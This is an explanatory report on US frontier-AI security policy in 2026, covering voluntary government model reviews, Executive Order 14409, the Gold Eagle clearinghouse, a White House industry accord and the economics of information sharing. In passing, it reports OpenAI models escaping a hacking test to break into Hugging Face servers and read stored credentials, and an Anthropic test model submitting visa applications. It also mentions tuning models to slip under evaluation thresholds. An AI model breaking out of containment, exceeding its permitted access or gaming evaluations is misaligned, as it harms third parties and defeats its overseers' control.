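# Voluntary or mandatory security rules for frontier AI: the United States' reliance on information sharing and innovation

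## What counts as a security rule for frontier AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. American companies that build them include OpenAI and Anthropic. A model that can find and repair faults in software can also help a hacker find them. To address this risk, the US federal government under President Biden ordered developers in 2023 to report on their largest models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and since then the government has relied mostly on companies voluntarily sharing information and submitting some models for testing. Members of Congress, companies and researchers now disagree about whether voluntary cooperation is enough.

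People use "rule" loosely in the debate over frontier AI security. Strictly, a binding rule is a legal duty with a penalty for breach. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a company to make or keep. Several other arrangements fall between the two, and most of them work better against some kinds of danger than others.

### Three security problems

Thieves may steal a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, and anyone who holds them can run it. RAND, an American policy research organisation, likens weights to crown jewels because they embody the developer's investment in data, computing and research, which a thief could exploit. In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, an alleged attempt to obtain company secrets. Tucker (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI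 employee accused of placing recording device*, reported that OpenAI had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data. Unauthorised use is a lesser harm than theft. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, described how outsiders reportedly reached the unreleased model in April 2026 by guessing its location, which let them use it but did not give them a copy.

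A second problem is misuse, where a person uses a model to harm someone else. The attacker doesn't need stolen weights and may be an ordinary paying customer. A criminal might point a model at a hospital's software, ask it to find a vulnerability (a flaw that lets an attacker break in or cause damage), and then ask for code to exploit it. AI companies, whose own products are part of the danger, have warned about it. According to CBS News' *Shocking details of OpenAI models' Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies signed an open letter in 2026 about the growing threat of AI-enabled attacks on American infrastructure.

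A model can also break into systems on its own. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test of their hacking skill and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI said the models did this while trying to complete the test.

These problems overlap. During the same episode, the models read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for a security monitoring tool, and defences that fail against a model on the inside may well fail against a thief. But each problem needs a different remedy. Protecting weights requires locks and staff vetting. Preventing misuse requires control over what customers can get a model to do. Preventing a model from attacking by itself requires better containment during experiments,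 before there are any customers.

### Open-weight and closed models

Which of these problems a rule can address depends on how the developer releases the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access, so it can watch for abuse, refuse requests, ban accounts or withdraw the model. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, so there is no need to steal it, and no one can recall the copies.

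That freedom can help defenders. After the July break-in, Hugging Face analysed the attack with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that this kept the attacker's data, and the credentials in it, inside the company. Using a closed model would have meant sending that material to another firm.

For a rule-maker, closed and open-weight models differ mostly in how late the developer can still restrict them. If testers find a dangerous ability in a closed model a week after release, the developer can still restrict it, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot restrict copies that people have already downloaded. Theft of a closed model has a similar effect, because the developer can no longer monitor or switch off the thief's copy.

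### The range of instruments

Governments and companies have seven main instruments for these problems. The table sets them out roughly from least to most binding.

| Instrument | Who decides | What happens to a firm that declines | Security problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | The firm chooses what to pass on | No legal penalty; it may lose sight of what others share | Mainly misuse, by warning defenders; also attempted theft |
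| Voluntary testing | The firm offers the model; testers report; the firm acts or does not | No legal penalty | Misuse, and a model's own break-ins if the tests cover them |
| Public commitments | The firm writes or signs the promise | Criticism | Whatever the promise covers |
| Mandatory disclosure | Lawmakers or an agency set the questions; the firm still runs its own security | A penalty for failing to report | All three, but only by informing the government |
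| Mandatory standards | Lawmakers or an agency set a minimum | Fines or orders to comply | Theft most readily; the others where a standard exists |
| Approval before release | An agency rules on each model | It may not release the model | Misuse above all |
| Liability after harm | A court | It cannot decline; it pays if it loses | Misuse and break-ins that injure someone able to sue |

Information sharing is the exchange of data on threats, flaws and incidents among companies and with government. It requires little of a company and can happen quickly, but outsiders cannot easily tell what a company has left out. A public commitment is easier to check because outsiders can compare the promise with what the company later does.

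In pre-release testing, a government or outside body examines a model before customers or the public can use it. When testing is voluntary, the developer gives the testers access, the testers try to elicit dangerous behaviour, and the developer decides what to do about their findings. A centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), named CAISI since 2025, is responsible for this testing in the federal government. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 keeps federal review voluntary and, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points out, expressly authorises no compulsory licence or clearance.

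The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) names some ways a voluntary review could miss a dangerous model. A major developer might decline to take part, the criteria for coverage might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risk. Only the first problem comes from the review being voluntary, since a mandatory review with narrow criteria or too little time would miss the same models.

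Mandatory disclosure and mandatory standards both rest on law, and the European Union and some American states already use versions of them, but they place very different demands on a firm. A company can satisfy a pure disclosure law by truthfully reporting that its security is poor, whereas a standard requires it to improve that security, so officials have to know what good security looks like. For protecting model weights, they could draw on existing information security frameworks, which RAND says have strong foundations. They would have less to draw on for a model that breaches security from inside.

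Under a rule requiring approval before release, a firm cannot release a model until it has permission. This is the strongest of the seven rules against misuse, and it suits open-weight models in particular because their weights cannot be recalled after release. But it would not have stopped the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during testing. Axios reports that the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI kept for internal use. Thieves can also steal a model's weights before its release. The event that triggers a rule therefore matters as much as the rule's legal force. A duty that begins when training begins can cover break-ins and thefts that happen before release.

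Liability fits awkwardly at the binding end of the scale because no official tells the firm in advance what to do. Yet the firm cannot opt out, and the prospect of paying damages may change its conduct long before any trial. Government lawyers can also act after the event. Within weeks of the break-in, the Alabama attorney general's office had sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states had asked the company to preserve documents. Liability is least useful against theft of weights, where the developer is the first victim and the thief may be a foreign government that American courts cannot reach. People later harmed by the stolen model might sue the developer for guarding it badly, but they would have to prove the connection between its poor security and their harm.

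### Executive Order 14110 and its repeal

The United States has had one federal disclosure requirement written for frontier AI. Leading companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. That October, President Biden made sharing safety data mandatory, as Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023) reported.

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The term meant broadly trained, general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed at a high level, or could easily be modified to do so, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security. The order's three examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting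 software vulnerabilities automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against those uses, which makes sense if the concern is that users could get around the safeguards or thieves could remove them.

A single reporting requirement addressed theft, misuse and a model's own behavior. Companies had to report on their training plans, how they protected the training process, who owned and possessed the model weights, and what physical and digital security protected those weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which people play the attacker to find a system's flaws. Until NIST wrote guidance for those tests, companies had to include the results of any they had run on biological weapons, the discovery of software vulnerabilities, and a model's capacity to copy or spread itself.

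Because dangerous ability is hard to define in advance, the order used computing power as a stand-in until Commerce could set better criteria. The reporting duty covered any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report if the machines were in one data centre, linked by fast connections, and could in theory perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster at that threshold, running at full speed, would take about twelve days to train a model at the 10²⁶ threshold.

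The legal power came from the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research group, describes as a Cold War-era law for ensuring the nation's defence. The Act lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. In a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), Commerce argued that makers of military equipment, signals devices and security software were building AI into their products, so the government needed to know which models existed, whether they worked reliably and how well they would withstand attack. This power let Commerce require a company to report on its security, but not to improve it.

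Commerce sent a compulsory survey to developers on 26 January 2024. That September it proposed a rule that would have made reporting routine. Each quarter, a company planning a training run or cluster above the thresholds within the next six months would have had to notify the department, then answer detailed questions within 30 days. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that reporting would take a total of 5,000 hours a year. With 15 companies reporting, that comes to about 330 hours each, a small burden for firms that can afford such computers. The estimate covers only paperwork, not the harm companies feared from handing over secrets, although the Act required the government to keep their answers confidential.

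On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked the order through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which also directed officials to review all actions taken under the earlier order and rescind, replace or amend them as appropriate. The duty had lasted less than fifteen months. Congress had never voted on it, so Trump could end it by executive order.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body, would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop, a news outlet on government technology, described its main role as "more or less the same", but Carvao (2025), writing at the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness.

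The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* partly supports each reading. The centre would continue testing models under voluntary agreements, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. The statement did not name evasion of human control, one of the three examples in Biden's order, although "such as" indicated that the list of risks was not exhaustive.

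The Congressional Research Service describes the wider change as an apparent move from AI safety, such as building human values into a model, to AI security, such as protecting AI from cyberattacks and other outside threats. Security in this sense covers the theft of a model's weights but not a model that breaks out by itself, because that threat comes from inside. Much of the work on preventing such breakouts had been called safety. According to the Service, the federal approach up to May 2026 relied largely on voluntary benchmarks and evaluations, partnerships with companies, and agencies' existing powers.

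## How the US voluntary system works in 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the voluntary approach a formal procedure. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the text of the order, invites developers to let the government examine models that are unusually good at hacking before other outsiders get them. It also sets up a joint effort to find and fix software flaws. The White House later completed, but did not publish, a framework for the examinations and signed a safety accord with six companies. None of this formally compels developers to do anything, but in June the government made one company take models offline and had another restrict a release.

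### One model's path through the order

If an American company is training a model that it expects to be better at hacking than anything on the market, it is up to the company to ask the government whether the model is a covered frontier model, meaning one whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold. It can ask while the model is still in development. President Trump's order, unlike President Biden's, has no computing threshold that triggers a duty, so a company that never asks breaks no rule.

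Officials then assess the model with classified benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. For hacking, the tasks might include finding a flaw in a program or breaking into a practice network. The order gave three departments 60 days to develop the process: the Treasury, the Defense Department (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through its cyber defence agency, CISA). The Commerce Department, whose centre at NIST already tests models, has only a consulting role.

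The NSA's director makes the final determination after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA. It is unclear what that determination covers, because the order mentions both the threshold and the designation of models before assigning "such a determination" to the director. On the broader reading, the director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company is not guaranteed to see the results for its own model.

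If the model qualifies, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". It could offer less time, such as a week. The period is counted back from the planned release to partners, although some news reports describe it as a review before public release. The public would presumably get the model after the partners, but the order does not specify how long after.

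Government access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. These conditions may matter more than the length of the review to a company whose weights are its most valuable asset. The Congressional Research Service expects participating firms to get closer security cooperation with defence and civilian agencies, but more probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and red-team results.

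The company and the government choose the trusted partners together. Early access is meant to give defenders a head start. A bank, for example, can use the model to find and fix flaws in its own software before criminals can get access to the same capability. The order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. These organisations need the help, but they probably also have the fewest staff to work through a long list of flaws.

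The order has no procedure for responding if the testers find something alarming. It does not direct the company to wait, add safeguards or cancel the release.

The order's clause against compulsory licensing limits only what officials can do under one section of the order. They cannot turn this review into a licence, but they can still use a different law to hold a model back, because the general provisions at the end of the order leave intact any authority that other laws give to federal agencies. Under the same provisions, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so a company that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model cannot sue under the order.

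The review also measures only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The 30 days lead up to a planned release, so they never start for a model that a company keeps for internal use, such as the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, a companion document that Trump issued on 5 June, focuses more on the theft of model weights. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs defence, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI, which could include joint testing and technical support. It also directs them to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff, so the government is keen to use the same products it is reviewing.

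One part of Executive Order 14409 rests on binding law. It directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers or to commit further crimes once inside. It cites existing statutes and puts no new duty on the companies that build AI models.

### The August framework

The order left the details of the review to a voluntary framework, due by 1 August. Officials were negotiating with companies by early July. The talks concerned standards for releasing advanced models, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Stan (2026) in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*.

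On 3 August, a White House official told Reuters that the administration had settled the details of its voluntary AI safety tests. The announcement came days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. The official did not immediately explain what the government would measure or how it would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House also declined to say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

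The next day, representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, went to the White House to go through the document with the Office of the National Cyber Director. In a detailed account of the meeting for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, 高 (2026) reported that the participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting, which casts some doubt on how final the framework was.

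Public knowledge of the framework comes from sources of very different strength:

| Point about the framework | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Developers may offer the government access for up to 30 days | The published order |
| The tests measure hacking ability | The published order |
| Officials have settled the details | A White House official whom Rozen does not name |
| It leaves out open-weight models for now | Two people familiar with the 4 August meeting, whom 高 does not name |
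| Only the companies at the meeting would get the details | White House confirmation, as 高 reports it |
| The score at which a model becomes "covered" | Classified |

In early August, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick shared the lead in dealing with AI companies. The White House had not settled on a single department or official to take charge.

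Weeks later, on 10 September, CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had still not released the framework.

### Testing agreements and the exchange of threat data

An older arrangement operates alongside the NSA's review. NIST's testing centre, CAISSI (formerly CAISI), inherited agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that give NIST access to each company's major new models before and after public release. Access after release is useful because users find uses and weaknesses that testers did not anticipate. The Congressional Research Service points out that the agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests and did not include every frontier company.

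CAISSI's remit extends beyond hacking, so it might catch a danger that the NSA's benchmarks would miss. The order does not explain how the two sets of tests relate to each other. A developer could go through both, or could reasonably conclude that the NSA review is enough. If it skipped the CAISSI tests, the government would learn less about dangers other than hacking.

The government learns about models through testing, but defenders also need information about attacks. To provide it, the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), with the Department of Homeland Security in the lead. An ISAC is an industry body through which firms in one sector exchange threat data. Executive Order 14409 does not mention the AI-ISAC and instead directs the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". An ISAC typically circulates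 warnings about attackers and their methods, which help a hospital block an attack, while a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities tries to get the flaws in the hospital's software fixed.

Treasury is an unusual home for such a body, but banks' concerns seem to explain the choice. Advanced models had made banks more afraid of an outage that would stop them from sending money. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries*, reported that threats to payment systems helped draw the Treasury secretary's attention to AI.

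The White House announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July, twelve days after the order's deadline for forming it. It serves both government and the private sector, according to Law360's *White House Unveils New AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *Gold Eagle* that the clearinghouse's purpose is to pool and rank flaws across critical infrastructure and coordinate the fixes.

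Under the order, participants first divide up the scanning so that they don't duplicate work or leave programs unsearched. The clearinghouse then checks that each reported flaw is real, so that software makers don't chase false alarms. Next it decides which flaws are most urgent, and finally it helps distribute the patches. AI speeds up the early steps most. Repair still depends on the software's maker writing a sound patch and on thousands of organisations installing it, sometimes on machines they cannot easily switch off.

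That may be why outside experts were unconvinced. In August, Geller (2026) reported in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that they thought the government's promises for Gold Eagle were overblown, but that it could help organisations decide what to patch first. The benefit is modest, but real for a utility with two security staff and hundreds of open flaws.

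Companies also have a legal reason to withhold information. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that a bank could expose itself to regulatory action or lawsuits by reporting flaws to the Gold Eagle clearinghouse. Each report is dated proof that the bank knew about a weakness. If criminals exploit that weakness before the bank fixes it, a plaintiff could use the report as evidence. Because of this risk, the voluntary scheme is likely to receive less information than it needs.

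Funding was also uncertain. The order relies on existing budgets, and the Congressional Research Service noted in July that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in the 2027 financial year. It also warned that a federal store of model details and threat data could itself attract attackers. That warning looked less theoretical by December, after a Treasury system was breached. *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) described bank regulators assuring a House committee of their vigilance after the breach. Even if the breach had nothing to do with Gold Eagle, a list of unrepaired flaws in American infrastructure would be far more valuable to attackers than most of what a finance ministry holds.

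### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The order covers the government's side of the arrangement. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers the companies' side. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and he ordered federal agencies to adopt it the same day. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the six leaders as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft attended the August meeting but is not among the six companies.

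The accord runs to two pages, one of them for signatures. It says that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they should keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
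- An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company repairs the problems they reveal.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This is close to how large companies already check their accounts, and it covers more than the June order. It applies during training, so it includes a model that escapes from a test months before release, and it extends to biological and chemical dangers. It also gives directors, who can dismiss a chief executive, a reason to ask about safety.

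The accord's weakness is that it doesn't yet set standards for the audits. The companies agreed only to meet regularly to establish them. Until they do, an auditor can check whether a company's controls work as the company designed them, but weak controls may pass that test. Mascellino's account of the terms includes no deadline, no duty to publish an audit and no penalty.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although it states that turning its measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Amodei, who has argued for slowing frontier development, called the accord only "a start". David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Both descriptions fit the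 text, which commits the companies to a structure but lets them decide its content.

Days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Vice President JD Vance and Bessent also have seats, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The Associated Press reported in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) that Trump said the task force would consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations.

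The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. This started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for working out how the government should handle the technology. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the members agreed to commission a study of AI risk from the president's council of science advisers. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". The last topic could include models that act against their developers' wishes, a subject the June order largely leaves out.

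A working group under Clayton and Cairncross is responsible for following up on the accord. Emil Michael, a senior defence official and one of the task force's vice chairs, will build a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The White House said the October meeting did not cover any new laws or rules, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

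That week, after an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications, the task force's leaders nevertheless warned companies that they would not tolerate delayed notification, inadequate corrective action or a failure to take responsibility. They named no penalty, but events in June had already given companies some idea of what the government could do.

### How voluntary the system is

In mid-June, about two weeks after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent Anthropic an export-control directive. 高 reported that the directive forced the company to take two of its top models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. The Congressional Research Service also says the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

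Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreign countries and, in many cases, to foreign nationals inside the United States. They were designed for goods and blueprints. A company that sells access to a model over the internet may have no quick way to separate American customers from everyone else, so an export order can force it to close the service. The June order leaves this kind of separate legal authority intact. The directive could stop Anthropic from offering its models without anyone calling it a licensing decision.

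Neither account identifies the specific regulation behind the directive or explains how the suspension ended. Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to question the basis for the restrictions on Anthropic and to ask what criteria officials used to assess models. They wanted clear and transparent rules set through legislation, rather than ad hoc instructions that kept changing.

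At the end of June, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small number of trusted partners at the government's request, and government officials approved access one customer at a time. The June order describes developers and the government choosing such partners together, but here, a month before the framework was due, officials could veto each one. OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose two products to a directive, which would have made the request hard to treat as optional.

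Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls the system "soft compliance". In her view, the programme is voluntary in name, but a company cannot refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security.

The two June cases support her, with some limits. Both happened before the framework existed, and a settled procedure might make sudden interventions rarer. Both also involved closed models whose developers could restrict access overnight. Officials can pressure a company only over a model they know to be dangerous. A developer that tells them little, or whose models they have not noticed, still has most of the freedom that the order promises. "Voluntary" accurately describes the law and most companies' position most of the time, but it poorly describes what happens to a leading developer whose model frightens the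 government.

This arrangement can be harder on such a developer than a binding rule. A licensing law would normally set criteria, a decision deadline and a way to appeal. Anthropic faced a compulsory measure whose grounds were unclear even to senators, and the June order provides no right to challenge an NSA designation.

The threat of compulsion could also change what companies share. If showing officials a dangerous model leads to a shutdown, the next company may show them less or wait longer to do so. The threat could equally push companies towards the review, since one that has cooperated for 30 days may feel safer from a surprise directive. Much depends on whether officials punish companies for reporting problems or for withholding them. The task force's October warning was directed at companies that report late or fail to fix problems, which at least gives them a reason to report early.

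### Secrecy and the NSA's two roles

In September a coalition of more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the August framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, led the effort. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) summarised their argument that secrecy strengthens the biggest laboratories while everyone else has to work without seeing the framework. The White House had previewed it for selected companies, and Semafor reported that smaller and open-source developers were generally left out of those conversations.

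The complaint applies most strongly to small companies with closed models. A large developer that has read the framework can plan its training and release dates around a review, while a small company may learn late that its model needs one. It is hard to judge how many companies this affects because the threshold is secret. If only the most expensive models exceed it, only the large developers have much to prepare for. Open-source developers need the framework less urgently while the government exempts open-weight models, but they would need it quickly if the exemption ended.

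There are good security reasons to classify the benchmarks themselves. Realistic hacking tasks may draw on flaws and techniques that the NSA knows about and foreign governments do not. Published tasks also tend to end up in training data, and a high score may then reflect memorization rather than skill. A developer that knew the exact threshold could also tune a model to score just below it while keeping most of its dangerous ability.

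These reasons for secrecy do not apply to the whole framework. A foreign intelligence service would gain little from learning how long officials take to answer a developer, what a hospital must show to become a trusted partner, or whom a company can call to dispute a result. The White House could publish those parts and keep the tests secret.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes something similar. Its main objection is that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside expert in a position to catch a mistake. The order eases this problem a little because three departments develop the benchmarks together and the director must consult others, but consultation gives none of them a veto.

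The NSA has a further conflict of interest because it breaks into foreign computer systems as well as helping to protect American ones. That experience makes it a good judge of whether a model is dangerous, but the agency also has its own uses for a model that hacks well and for any unknown flaws a review uncovers. The order protects developers' property and confidentiality during government access, but it does not require the agency to tell anyone outside government what it finds.

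To separate the roles, the Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as outside assessors. Its candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on funding from the developers whose models they would assess. Government officials would still make the final decision, as they do under FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions those partners perform.

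The proposal shows that outsiders can check the tests without publishing them, but it does less to make the assessors independent of the government. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors and pays for much of their work. The assessors would probably catch a badly designed benchmark, but they might be slower to object if the NSA preferred a threshold that suited its own needs. An extra assessor also takes time. The Federation considers this manageable because the centres already have staff and contracts in place, but the government has the model for 30 days at most.

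## The case for information sharing and fast innovation

Supporters of the voluntary system accept that frontier models can do serious damage. They think the country will be safer if companies keep improving the models, tell officials and each other what goes wrong, and get the best models to defenders quickly. They also think a licensing agency would slow all of this down. The June order starts from the same idea. Its first line, quoted in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* from CSIS, a Washington research institute, credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation".

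The position allows for some law. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wants existing agencies to regulate AI within their own fields. The Food and Drug Administration would handle diagnostic tools, for example, and the Federal Aviation Administration would handle drones. In the Milken Institute's *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director* (2026), he said that attempts to write "one single law for AI" tend to fail. He does want Congress to pass a national framework in place of separate state laws, because differing state laws favour companies rich enough to hire lawyers in all fifty states.

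Some independent scholars share the preference for light rules, though they disagree about the order. According to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models*, Juan Londoño of the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute called the order imperfect but "a step in the right direction" and welcomed the fact that it is voluntary. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) objects that even a voluntary review gives the government too much control.

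Between them, officials and scholars make five arguments. Each depends on different facts, so one could fail without damaging the rest.

### Rules go out of date

At the Black Hat security conference in August, shortly after the Hugging Face break-in, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" its adoption. CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026) reports that he instead wanted a "flexible, adaptable structure" through which industry and government could share information and respond to each breach as it happened.

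The argument is that models and methods of attack change within months, faster than officials can write a binding rule. By the time the rule applied, companies would be spending money on an old danger while a new one went unaddressed. Officials should therefore rely on arrangements they can change quickly.

President Biden's reporting duty fits this account fairly well, since the Commerce Department needed more than ten months just to propose its detailed rule.

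The premises are strongest against rules that specify a particular test or threshold. They are much weaker against a duty to report a break-in within three days, because that duty would mean the same thing whatever the latest model could do. Technical details also need not be slow to change. *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier 2026), a Cato commentary, suggests that evaluators could update their standards continuously, while slower procedures would apply only when the government wanted to block a release or impose a similarly severe penalty.

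The NSA's classified benchmarks become outdated as quickly as any other test. Officials can revise them without a public rulemaking, which is an advantage of the voluntary approach, but outsiders cannot tell whether they do. Cairncross's argument would be weaker if a binding rule in some fast-moving field had stayed useful for years without a rewrite, or if an agency had revised its technical requirements about as often as companies released new products.

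### Firms speak more freely when disclosure is safe

A company usually learns about a security breach or a dangerous model before the government does. The details may embarrass the company or help someone sue it. If officials can use a company's report to punish it, its lawyers will delay the report and leave out details. Supporters of information sharing conclude that if the government wants to hear about problems early, it should promise not to use reports against the companies that submit them.

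The administration has sought to extend the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies from some lawsuits over the threat data they share. Cairncross said in February that a ten-year extension "would be great", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Touts 10-Year Extension of Cybersecurity Law* (2026). Supporters can also point to voluntary cooperation. CSIS notes that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had all agreed to government testing before public release by the time Trump signed the June order.

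The Internet Governance Project, whose scholars otherwise favour voluntary cooperation, objects that the legal barriers to sharing are "a myth". It points out that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have maintained for over two decades that legitimate exchanges of technical threat data do not break antitrust law. That answers the fear that competitors will get into trouble for talking to each other, but it does not settle the worry about lawsuits over banks' reports to Gold Eagle.

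Even if companies are right to fear that their disclosures will be used against them, that is a stronger reason to protect disclosures than to keep them voluntary. Congress could require a company to report an incident and also bar regulators from using the report against it. Under Biden's reporting requirement, reports were already both mandatory and confidential.

The clearest evidence against the argument would be a legal shield that failed to increase information sharing. The Internet Governance Project believes this has already happened under the 2015 Act, whose automated exchange lost 65% of its participants after 2020. A mandatory scheme that produced fuller reports than a voluntary one covering similar firms would be equally damaging to the argument.

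### The economics of sharing

Besides fearing lawsuits, a company may keep quiet because it prefers to use other companies' findings without sharing its own. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) modelled this problem when ISACs were new. In the model, a firm acting alone spends on security until the last dollar prevents only one dollar of expected loss. When firms share what they learn, each can reach the same level of protection for less money, because part of the other firms' spending also protects it.

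For example, using invented numbers, suppose that firms A and B would each lose $100 million a year to breaches if they spent nothing on security, and that spending *s* million dollars cuts a firm's expected loss to 100/(1 + *s*) million. A firm acting alone does best by spending $9 million, which leaves an expected loss of $10 million and a total cost of $19 million. Spending another $1 million would prevent only about $0.9 million more in losses.

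Now suppose the firms share, and half of each firm's spending produces findings that are equally useful to the other. Each firm needs to spend only $6 million, because the other's findings are worth another $3 million to it. Its expected loss is still $10 million, so its total cost falls to $16 million. If sharing costs each firm $1 million in staff time and legal risk, the total is $17 million, still $2 million less than acting alone.

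But B could take A's findings and withhold its own. A would get nothing back, so it would return to spending $9 million. Half of that would be useful to B, so B could cut its spending to $4.5 million. The table gives each firm's total yearly cost, in millions of dollars, if both know who is sharing before they set their budgets.

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | A: 17; B: 17 | A: 20; B: 14.5 |
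| A withholds | A: 14.5; B: 20 | A: 19; B: 19 |

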